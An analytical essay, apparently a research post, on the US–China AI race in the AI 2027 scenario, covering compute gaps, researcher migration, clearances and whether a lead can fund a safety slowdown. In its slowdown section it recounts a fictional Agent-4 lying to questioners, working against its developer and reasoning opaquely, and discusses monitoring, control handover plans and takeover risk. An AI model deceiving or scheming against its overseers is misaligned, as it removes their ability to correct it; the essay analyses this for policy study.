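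Some methods also give the company with more compute an advantage. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A company that has only enough compute for small tests might abandon such a design without learning how well it works at scale. Davidson thinks such methods are only a small obstacle to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. But that judgment is about one company over time, and the effect could be larger between two companies with very different amounts of compute.

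### Why the real lag hasn't grown

The simple version of the compounding argument does not fit the past two years. Chinese developers have had perhaps a tenth of the compute of the largest American ones. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, they should therefore have progressed at 40% of the leader's pace, falling another 0.6 months behind every month. Between September 2024 and July 2026, their lag would have grown by 13 months, but it showed no clear trend on Epoch AI's index.

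Cheap imitation is the most likely reason, and it helps a follower more the further behind it is. Suppose that copying closes a tenth of the lag each month. Then

monthly growth in the lag = 0.6 − 0.1 × the lag in months.

A company three months behind falls further back, and one nine months behind gains ground, until the lag settles at six months in both cases. If America's advantage in compute doubled to 20 to 1, the follower's own pace would fall to about 30% of the leader's, but the lag would settle at seven months, only one month longer.

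This is a sketch, and the rate of copying was chosen to produce a six-month lag. It also assumes that a company with fewer chips can copy as quickly as before, which is doubtful when copying requires a large training run. But it fits the record better than steady compounding does, and it suggests that compounding would take over if copying stopped, with the lag starting to grow by 0.6 months a month. In the scenario, copying has largely stopped by August 2027, so DeepCent could fall steadily behind even though real companies in a worse position have not.

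### China's chips and the new rule

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and China's share had been falling. The scenario gives China 12% in mid-2026, but Dean counts the chips China uses, including about half of those owned in the rest of the world, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. If DeepCent had only 5% of the world's compute against OpenBrain's 20%, its compute would be two halvings below OpenBrain's instead of one. Its pace would fall to 60% of 60%, or 36%, of OpenBrain's, and its lag would grow by about 0.64 months a month.

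The American half of the forecast has held up well. In the scenario, OpenBrain's data centers need 6 gigawatts of power in 2026. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of that year. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, close to the 10 that Dean expected the leading company to have.

China's access to foreign data centers became much less certain when the new American licensing rule took effect in November 2026. Renting had let Chinese companies use Nvidia's processors without importing them. Alibaba, for example, reportedly had another company operate Nvidia chips for it in Johor, Malaysia. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are now approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19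 in late November, though the rule may not be the only reason.

Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas compute. That is a larger slowdown than one might expect from the supplement's figures, in which a company with a tenth of the compute keeps 40% of its pace. On those figures, a company has to lose more than four fifths of its compute before its pace halves. Moonshot may rent that much of its compute abroad, or the final training run may account for most of the delay, since a run of a given size takes twice as long on half the chips. Kimi K3 was an unusually large model. If training is the bottleneck, Moonshot could keep closer to its schedule by releasing smaller models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4.

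### If AI research doesn't run away

AI 2027's compute argument is most worrying when AI speeds up research by 10 or 25 times, because a lag of a few months then equals years of research at the normal pace. There are several objections to those speedup estimates.

New ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe this with a number, *r*. Each time the total research ever done doubles, the AIs' research ability doubles *r* times. If *r* is above 1, each improvement helps produce the next one sooner, and progress accelerates. If it's below 1, progress slows down unless the company adds chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an *r* of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think it is probably near or below 1.

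Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the lower estimates give too little weight to algorithms that make entirely new abilities possible. That may be right, but nobody has measured it. They are also much less certain than the story conveys. They expect an AI that matches the best human researchers, but works faster, to be followed about four months later by one that is vastly better. Their 80% interval for that step runs from two weeks to 56 years.

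Diminishing returns also change how much a lead matters. AI 2027 gives the example of a company whose multiplier jumps to 100. The cost of training a model like GPT-4 might then halve every 3.65 days, but it would level off after five to ten halvings, so the rapid gains would end within a few weeks. A follower three months behind would reach the same level three months later, when the leader had improved only a little more. The leader would have a large advantage in the meantime, but the gap would then close, even though the lag was still three months.

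Another objection comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a tenth of research time goes to something AI can't speed up, research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that a better researcher also chooses better experiments and so needs fewer of them. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one reader complained that the post hardly mentioned compute. The reader expected that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all working 1,000 times as fast, would speed up mathematics by more than 1,000 times, since it needs no chips for experiments. AI research does need them, so the example doesn't show that AI research could overcome its most important bottleneck.

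If multipliers stopped at 10, DeepCent would still fall behind for lack of chips, but a two-month lag would never equal more than 20 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the scenario, multipliers rise above 10, and a two-month lag comes to equal several years of ordinary progress.

So far, AI progress has accelerated while China's lag has stayed about the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which Chinese companies learned to build within months. An acceleration that came from the leader's private AIs would be harder to copy, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that one may have begun.

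How much a company learns from its experiments also depends on the skill of its researchers, not just its chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing and interpreting experiments better. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate that having a tenth of the compute makes research 2.5 times slower. If both figures are roughly right, a company with much better researchers could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

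## Chinese research talent

AI 2027 accepts that brilliant researchers have made up for scarce compute in the past, and cites DeepSeek's V3 as an example. It expects this to stop once AIs do the research, which happens in both countries by late 2027 in its scenario. How much China gains from its researchers therefore depends on how long humans keep doing the research.

In AI 2027, human researchers become less important in stages. Kokotajlo and colleagues separate research engineering, which is designing and running experiments, from research taste, which is judging what to study and which experiments are worth running. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good at engineering as the best human experts, but three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists still have better taste. Taste is harder to train because it takes longer to find out whether a choice was good, and there is less data to learn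 from. By June, most of the staff can't contribute anything useful. The best researchers still can, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

Even in June 2027, removing all the humans would halve OpenBrain's pace, about as much as losing four fifths of its compute. But very few people make this contribution. Early that year, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers know everything Agent-2 can do, and 140 of them work on making models more capable. In a race like this, a few hundred excellent people matter more than the size of a country's workforce.

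Researchers would matter for longer if automation came later, as the scenario's authors now expect. Someone who started a doctorate in 2026 could finish it before Lifland's median date for AI taking over coding.

### Where the authors of leading papers come from

China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to a count by the data firm Digital Science reported in The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. The count is a better guide to the size of China's research workforce than to its strength, because 47% of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

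Most figures for the best researchers are based on papers from a single conference, NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious in AI. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, popularized the method. It sampled researchers with accepted papers and recorded where they took their first degree, where they studied afterward and where they worked. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy for nationality. NeurIPS accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, so MacroPolo treated researchers published there as roughly the top 20% of the field.

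The Economist repeated the exercise with 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference. The table combines these results with figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
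| Belong to a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Belong to an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree: now in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at American institutions: have a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

China produces more of these authors than it used to, and it keeps more of them. If only the share it produces had changed since 2019, about 19% of authors would be in China (50% × 37%), and if only the share it keeps had changed, about 20% would be. Because both changed, more than a third are. The Economist calculates that if the trend of the past decade continues, leading researchers in China will outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028.

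America's share can fall while its number of good researchers grows. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025. If the average number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors at American institutions doubled, while the number at Chinese ones grew about twelvefold. By the same calculation, America had more than twice as many authors with Chinese first degrees in 2025 as in 2019, though a smaller share of all such authors.

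America also did better at the very top, at least until recently. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, far more of the top 2% of researchers worked in America than in any other country. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, tracks the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. American institutions contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while the Chinese total rose from 33 to 41.

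All these counts depend on people publishing their work. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at secretive companies. In Stanford HAI's data, companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, even though their share of notable models was growing. The counts therefore increasingly miss the researchers who build the best American models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish detailed reports, so China's share of authors probably overstates its share of the people working at the frontier.

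### The people behind DeepSeek

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the careers of 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, an open catalog of research publications, and found institutions for 201 of them. Of those, 111 (55%) had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, most of them for a single year, and 15 were at one in 2025.

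In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose institutions it could identify, 145 (53.5%) had belonged only to Chinese ones. According to the update, most of the earlier findings had become more pronounced, but the share of authors who had belonged only to Chinese institutions fell slightly, and the share with American experience rose from 24% to 30%.

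Neither count includes only researchers. The V3 paper has 197 authors, including about 30 who labeled data and 17 who worked in business or compliance. The career data look unreliable too. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a maker of fuel cells. One member of DeepSeek's core team supposedly worked for Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. OpenAlex has probably confused some DeepSeek engineers with other people with the same name.

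Such mistakes attribute foreign experience to people who may never have left China, so the true share of home-trained authors is probably higher than 55%. The strongest evidence that China can train frontier researchers without foreign universities is The Economist's finding that none of the core contributors to R1 had a degree from outside China.

Zegart and Johnston also used citations to challenge the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with beginners. The median member of DeepSeek's 31-person core team had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the median author of OpenAI's o1 report. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's whole team, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249. By 2026 that median had risen to 681, partly because many people had cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. Citations are therefore partly a result of the company's success and can't fully explain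 it.

Degrees and citations also don't measure research taste, the human skill that stays useful longest in AI 2027. They don't show who has experience with very large training runs either, which people mostly get by working at a company with enough chips. A table of first degrees doesn't distinguish a Tsinghua graduate who spent five years at Google from one who never left Beijing.

### Staying in America or going home

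Most Chinese researchers who settled in America have stayed. Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 had a first degree from China and were at an American institution. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 of them still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* reports that through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in America also stayed for at least five years.

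The effect of losing one researcher in ten over six years depends on who leaves. The ten who left included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. Three years later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best Chinese model of the summer. Two of the others took leading AI jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. If Yang had stayed in America, China's measured lag in July 2026 might have been longer, though another Chinese company could have taken Moonshot's place.

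More recent graduates seem readier to return. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This is consistent with the finding that 87% stayed, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already established in America in 2019, while The Economist's figure covers a newer group and degrees from any foreign country. Most Chinese researchers who finish graduate degrees in America still stay there, according to The Economist. Those who had gone back told its reporters that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours.

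America is also attracting fewer AI researchers and developers from abroad. Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The underlying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so more people leaving could explain some of the fall. This net inflow averaged 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025, so America still gained more people than it lost. The company that supplied the data doesn't track researchers in China, so the figures can't show whether China gained the people America failed to attract.

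American companies still depend heavily on people from China, though estimates of their share vary by group. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025, half of the lab's researchers were Chinese, according to a leaked staff list. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. But the 483 include people in marketing, design and management, and the 15% leaves out anyone born in China who took every degree abroad. The share among the researchers who matter most to GPT-5 could be much higher than 15%, or a little lower.

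### Visas and travel permits

The American government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and to stay. Since 2018 it has restricted some student visas, and officials have discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers, but the cases often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to institutions in China.

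Supporters of these measures want to keep American research from reaching the Chinese military. Critics such as Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argue that the measures harm America more than China. The NeurIPS figures partly support the critics, since Chinese graduates who don't go to America are increasingly likely to do strong research at home. But the share who stayed in China was already rising before the latest restrictions, and better Chinese universities and jobs explain some of the increase.

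China recruits researchers and restricts their movement. The Qiming Plan offers people who return salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Similar limits had long applied to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that officials had earlier warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting America, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that the US government might detain them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes further rules, in force since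 July 1, that limit companies' ability to send technical staff across borders.

In AI 2027, DeepCent's researchers end up living in a guarded complex. Travel permits are a mild version of that restriction, and they began at about the time China starts bringing its researchers together in the scenario.

In the short run, both countries' policies help China keep its researchers, but restricting travel also has drawbacks for Chinese companies. A researcher in California may hesitate to take a job in Beijing if it means asking permission for every trip abroad. Chinese staff who can't travel will hear less of what American researchers discuss at conferences and over dinner. Chinese companies have stayed close to the leaders partly by learning quickly what works elsewhere, so having fewer of these conversations could lengthen their lag a little.

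### Whether researchers can make up for chips

Optimists about China's prospects expect its large home-trained workforce to close the gap. The Hoover Institution draws this lesson from DeepSeek and argues that chip controls may slow China but won't stop it. There is good evidence that skill can replace some compute. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese companies had made genuine innovations, largely because they had to. DeepSeek designed a form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to one another) that needs less computation and memory, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built another that handles up to a million tokens much more efficiently. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also stores its parameters in a compact number format, which makes it cheaper to run.

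The alternative view is that such savings can't replace chips. Chan told Congress that if only compute and a race to human-level general AI mattered, America would have the decisive advantage. Lin Junyang doubted that a Chinese company would take the lead because of the same chip shortage.

So far, more talent hasn't closed the gap. China's share of NeurIPS authors more than tripled between 2019 and 2025, but its lag on Epoch AI's index has shown no clear trend since late 2024. China's share of the world's compute was falling in the same period, so better researchers may have kept the lag from growing. We can't separate the two effects, because talent and compute were changing together.

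Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic's acceleration, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, gives a rough idea of how much extra labor would make up for less compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 10^(0.45/0.55), or about 6.6, times as much research labor to keep pace. China had only about 1.2 times as many NeurIPS authors as America in 2025. With that advantage, the follower would move at 38% of the leader's pace, barely faster than the 35% it would manage with equal numbers. Twice as many researchers would raise this to 52%.

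The scenario assumes a smaller gap in compute. DeepCent has half as much as OpenBrain, so it would need only about 1.8 times as much research labor to keep up. If The Economist's projection for 2028 were right, China could supply that labor, provided it merged its labs to pool their chips and people still did most of the research.

This calculation favors China because it treats the whole country as one team. China's researchers work for dozens of companies and universities, and only about 150 people did research and engineering on DeepSeek's V3. The calculation also treats all researchers as equally good. A smaller group could make up the difference if its members were much better, but nothing in the data suggests that Chinese researchers are that much better. Scarce chips may also encourage the caution that Yao Shunyu saw in Chinese research, since a failed experiment wastes a larger share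 of a company's computing power when it can run only a few.

Automation could also weaken China's advantage in numbers. Once AIs do most of the research, a company's research labor depends mainly on its chips, so China's large supply of graduates would add little. A few people with excellent research taste could still be valuable in either country, as they are at OpenBrain in June 2027.

### The cost of security clearances

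In AI 2027, America gives up some of its talent. In May 2027, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some of its non-American staff, along with people whose political views look suspicious and some who sympathize with AI safety. Similar measures follow at other American AI companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the loss "only somewhat costly" because AIs are already doing so much of the work.

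That is plausible for May 2027 in the story. If losing every human would halve OpenBrain's pace a month later, losing some of them should slow it by less than half. But the same rule would do far more harm at a company where people still do most of the research. If such a company lost 15% of its research labor, the share of GPT-5's contributors with a Chinese degree, its pace would fall by about 9% under Tadepalli's formula, and it would lose about one month of progress over a year. If it lost 35%, the share of authors at American institutions with a Chinese first degree, its pace would fall by 21%, and it would lose about two and a half months, a large part of a six-month lead.

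Both figures are illustrations, since many Chinese-born staff are American citizens or could get a clearance, and a rule might also exclude people from other countries. The damage would be greater if the company lost its best researchers, or if they took their knowledge to a Chinese competitor. It would be smaller if the company could hire replacements from other American labs, though those labs would have to replace them too.

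A company might accept that drawback to prevent a theft, which in the scenario takes an estimated four to eight months off China's lag. But OpenBrain's clearances come three months after China has stolen Agent-2, and they don't catch the last spy, who isn't a Chinese national.

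## How much slowdown America's lead could pay for

America's lead matters most to the plot of AI 2027 in October 2027, when the committee has to decide whether the lead is long enough for OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does stop, and uses its lead for safety work instead of further progress. The ending gives enough figures to check whether a two-month lead could have been enough.

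### What the slowdown costs OpenBrain

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It has about ten specialists in alignment, the work of making AIs pursue the goals people intend, and brings in several dozen more from outside. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research, catch them telling contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut it down.

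Agent-4 thinks in streams of numbers that humans can't read, but its replacement, Safer-1, has to think in English. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but that researchers would notice any serious plotting. However, Safer-1 makes algorithmic research only 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain's AIs had reached 10x in June and 25x in August, so the switch sets the company back about three months, to late July, which is more than its two-month lead over China.

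By January 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October and also has the right goals, so the slowdown has set the company back three months. At OpenBrain's earlier pace, DeepCent would have reached Agent-4's level in December, a month before Safer-2. At 60% of that pace, which the scenario's supplements imply for a company with half the compute, DeepCent would have reached it in late January. Both dates are close to the one in the scenario, where the two companies have similar AIs in December.

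Two months was enough only because OpenBrain had help. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain. They sell it most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. (American companies have 70% altogether, but the rest is too scattered or too important to other users.)

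According to the supplements' figures, 2.5 times as many chips would roughly double OpenBrain's pace. If all the extra chips had arrived at the start of November, OpenBrain would have made four months of progress at its old pace in the two months to January. Without the extra chips, the rebuild would have taken about five months instead of three, and DeepCent would have gone ahead. The merger therefore saves OpenBrain about two months, which is as long as its original lead.

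The government had prepared the merger in August in case China threatened to catch up, so a plan for racing ended up supporting safety. The merger works because the other companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the new organization. It also gives a small group control over most of the world's advanced AI, and a few members of that group fantasize about taking over the world.

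Cyberattacks provide the rest of the help. In December they slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to take precautions such as checking each dataset many times for tampering. By February they slow it by 40%, so three months of work takes five. China attacks OpenBrain too, but slows it less.

In February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent-1 has one of 150. OpenBrain's multiplier has almost tripled in a month, so it passed 150 only about a week earlier, which makes its lead about a week. AI 2027's supplements imply a longer lead, because DeepCent has a fifth of OpenBrain's compute and should progress at about 30% of OpenBrain's pace even without cyberattacks. At that rate, it would fall more than a month behind between December and February. Safety work may account for the difference, since OpenBrain has to train and discard many misaligned models to get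 a good one, but AI 2027 gives no breakdown.

The three months allowed for the slowdown is the least certain figure here. If AIs speed up safety research 20 times, as much as other research, two months could contain more than three years of ordinary safety work. Nobody knows whether three years would be enough. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, writes that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Even in the story, Safer-3 thinks that going more cautiously could reduce the risk of losing control of its successors. Some of the staff beg for more time in April, but they don't get it because DeepCent is too close behind.

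### The same slowdown with other leads

The table keeps the three-month rebuild, including the help from the merger, and changes only OpenBrain's starting lead. It leaves out the cyberattacks.

| Lead in October 2027 | DeepCent's multiplier at that point | Position in January if DeepCent moves at OpenBrain's earlier pace | Position in January if DeepCent moves at 60% of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
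| None | 70x | 3 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 2 months | 25x | 1 month behind | About level |
| 8 months | 3x | 5 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| 18 months | 1.5x | 15 months ahead | 27 months ahead |

The last column can exceed the original lead because a slower DeepCent needs more time to make the same progress. At 60% of the pace, DeepCent needs more than 13 months to close an eight-month lead, and the rebuild takes up three of those months. If DeepCent can still copy American methods, the third column is safer to use.

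If OpenBrain had no lead, it could use the merged compute to catch up again in about six weeks, starting in January, assuming its safer models improve as fast as DeepCent's. But China would have the better AI for more than four months, long enough to use it against America or to lose control of it. A company in this position can take only measures that barely slow it down, unless its rival stops too. OpenBrain's CEO proposes something like this in October, with more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 while work continues at almost full speed.

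A two-month lead leaves enough time for only one attempt at a rebuild, and even that requires the merger.

If China had not stolen Agent-2, OpenBrain's lead would have been about eight months. That would be enough for a five-month rebuild without the merger, with at least three months left over. OpenBrain could give its staff the extra time they ask for in April, and America would not need to attack Chinese data centers. But OpenBrain would need much better security, because a theft during the slowdown could wipe out its lead. If China had a 5% chance of stealing the best model each month, it would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding within eight months and a 60% chance within 18.

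With an 18-month lead, OpenBrain could try an approach to alignment, find that it didn't work, and start again several times. But DeepCent would eventually build its own equivalent of Agent-4, and an American lead wouldn't make that model safe. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its AI has the wrong goals. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks a quick fix that seems good enough to everyone present, but the fix fails. Even a long lead would therefore require a plan for when the follower catches up, such as sharing the safety methods that worked.

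### The nearest rival sets the limit

A lead over China doesn't help a company slow down if an American competitor is about to pass it. This hardly matters in Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI 2027, because the theft makes DeepCent OpenBrain's closest rival. In July 2027 of that scenario, the other American companies are only releasing models close to what OpenBrain had in January.

Real American companies are closer together than that. Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of 2025 put the leading ones within about two months of one another. On Epoch AI's index, Google took first place from OpenAI twice in 2025 and lost it within about a month each time. If only one American company had stopped in 2025, another would probably have overtaken it within one to three months, well before a Chinese company could have.

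Harms made this objection soon after AI 2027 came out. He thought it "very wrong" to imagine one company leading its competitors by three months or more, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within "spitting distance" of each other. He expected ideas to keep leaking between them. Someone on the scenario's team replied that the race among the American companies had turned out to be more neck-and-neck than the team had realized. That person blamed OpenAI's faltering and still thought it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead in a few years.

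*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that expresses the limit as a formula. In the model, each team starts with some level of capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*, where *s* is the safety level it chose, between 0 and 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures how hostile the rivals are.

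Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake by accepting a safety level just below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It holds back as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

If the rivals are complete enemies (*e* = 1), the leader can slow down by exactly the length of its lead. If complete safety requires a three-month slowdown, a two-month lead allows two thirds of that and leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster. If the rivals are half as hostile, the same lead is enough for complete safety. The limit therefore depends on hostility as well as the size of the lead. An American competitor two months behind might allow as much caution as a Chinese one four months behind, provided the two American companies mind losing to each other half as much as they would mind losing to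 the Chinese one.

A merger, or a law that made every American company slow down at once, would make China the closest rival. America could then slow down by as much as its lead over China, which was probably seven or eight months in mid-2026 if unreleased models count, instead of the month or two between its own companies. Having fewer companies may also help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when an industry splits a fixed pool of resources among more companies, more of the pool goes to speed.

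### Proposals for using the time

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the options by how much political will they require. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its lead of two to nine months, which it uses to hand the work over to AIs quickly, even if the result is "janky". In Plan D, hardly anyone in charge is interested, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited compute. OpenBrain's slowdown starts as Plan C, with a lead at the bottom of Greenblatt's range, and is able to continue because the government joins in.

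The AI Futures Project uses the same letters a little differently in its newer scenario, *AI 2040*. According to the website Timewell, the scenario's Plan B is to sabotage China, Plan C is to use up some of the lead on safety, and Plan D is to race at full speed. There is also a Plan S, which is to halt indefinitely.

A company following Plan C has to choose when to stop. Stopping early leaves it with AIs that are easier to control but less help with safety research, while later AIs can do more of the work but may already be plotting. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* mostly favors waiting until AIs are just capable enough to take over the work. It accepts some risk of losing control on the way in exchange for more time to make the handover safe. It lists a large lead as one reason to slow down differently. In AI 2027, OpenBrain faces a similar tradeoff and stops only after Agent-4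 has started working against it, when each month of delay gives up years of ordinary research.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. If all progress stopped during each wait, a lead of seven or eight months would cover two to four waits. Each wait should use up less of the lead than that, because a company could keep working with its older AIs. If those gave it half the speed, a 90-day wait would shorten the lead by about 45 days. A legal requirement would bind every leading American company, so none could use the wait to pass another, but it would not apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot. America would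 have to rebuild its lead between waits, or the lead would run out after a few generations of models.

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Keeping the option to slow down also requires a lead, or an agreement that could replace one.

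The AI Futures Project prefers an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan in *AI 2040* depends on joint regulation with China. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is racing ahead. Neither country would need a lead for this. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, whereas the merger in AI 2027 concentrates it.

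The obvious worry is that a country would cheat by running a secret project. To win, the project would have to escape detection and still progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project gives that less than a 10% chance in its scenario and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader objected that China could gain even from a failed secret project, because the agreement would have slowed America in the meantime. The objection has some merit, since a country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader. If America were eight months ahead when it signed, it could discover a violation several months late and still be ahead when it responded.

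Others would keep racing. Their case is that if the AIs turn out to be controllable, a pause gives up an advantage for nothing, and a rival that doesn't pause could end up with overwhelming power. AI 2027 quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's strategy, "We win, they lose", and has the President adopt it in February 2028. In the scenario, the AI Safer-3 also warns the President that doing nothing would let China get ahead.

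Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it survivable. A country in a close race puts most of its researchers and AIs into improving capabilities and fending off its opponent, so it is betting that it can control dangerous AI with less safety research. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race and fix safety along the way. It is weaker against people who think the AIs will be easy to control, because they don't expect to need much safety research.

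### Whether a longer lead makes restraint likelier

Anthropic expects that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models without proper safety checks and governments would avoid rules that might slow them down. It also thinks talks with China on AI safety would go best if America had a large advantage. The lead it hopes for, 12 to 24 months, is several times as long as the slowdown in AI 2027. But in the future Anthropic describes, America uses its lead to set rules, sell its products abroad and deter its enemies. That lead is still growing in 2028, and it would be shrinking if America were using much of it to slow development.

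In AI 2027, a larger lead doesn't make OpenBrain more willing to slow down. For much of 2026, OpenBrain is six months ahead of DeepCent and uses the time to go faster. In September 2027, its leaders say a pause would be too dangerous because DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes to slow down anyway because of public pressure and its members' fear of Agent-4. In the other, the lead has grown to three months by November and China is offering large concessions for a treaty, but OpenBrain's leaders see no need for a pause and ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

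These are choices by the scenario's authors, so they show that a longer lead might not bring restraint, but not how often that would happen. Game theory gives somewhat better reasons for hope. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and the danger depends on how far the more capable company is above that level.

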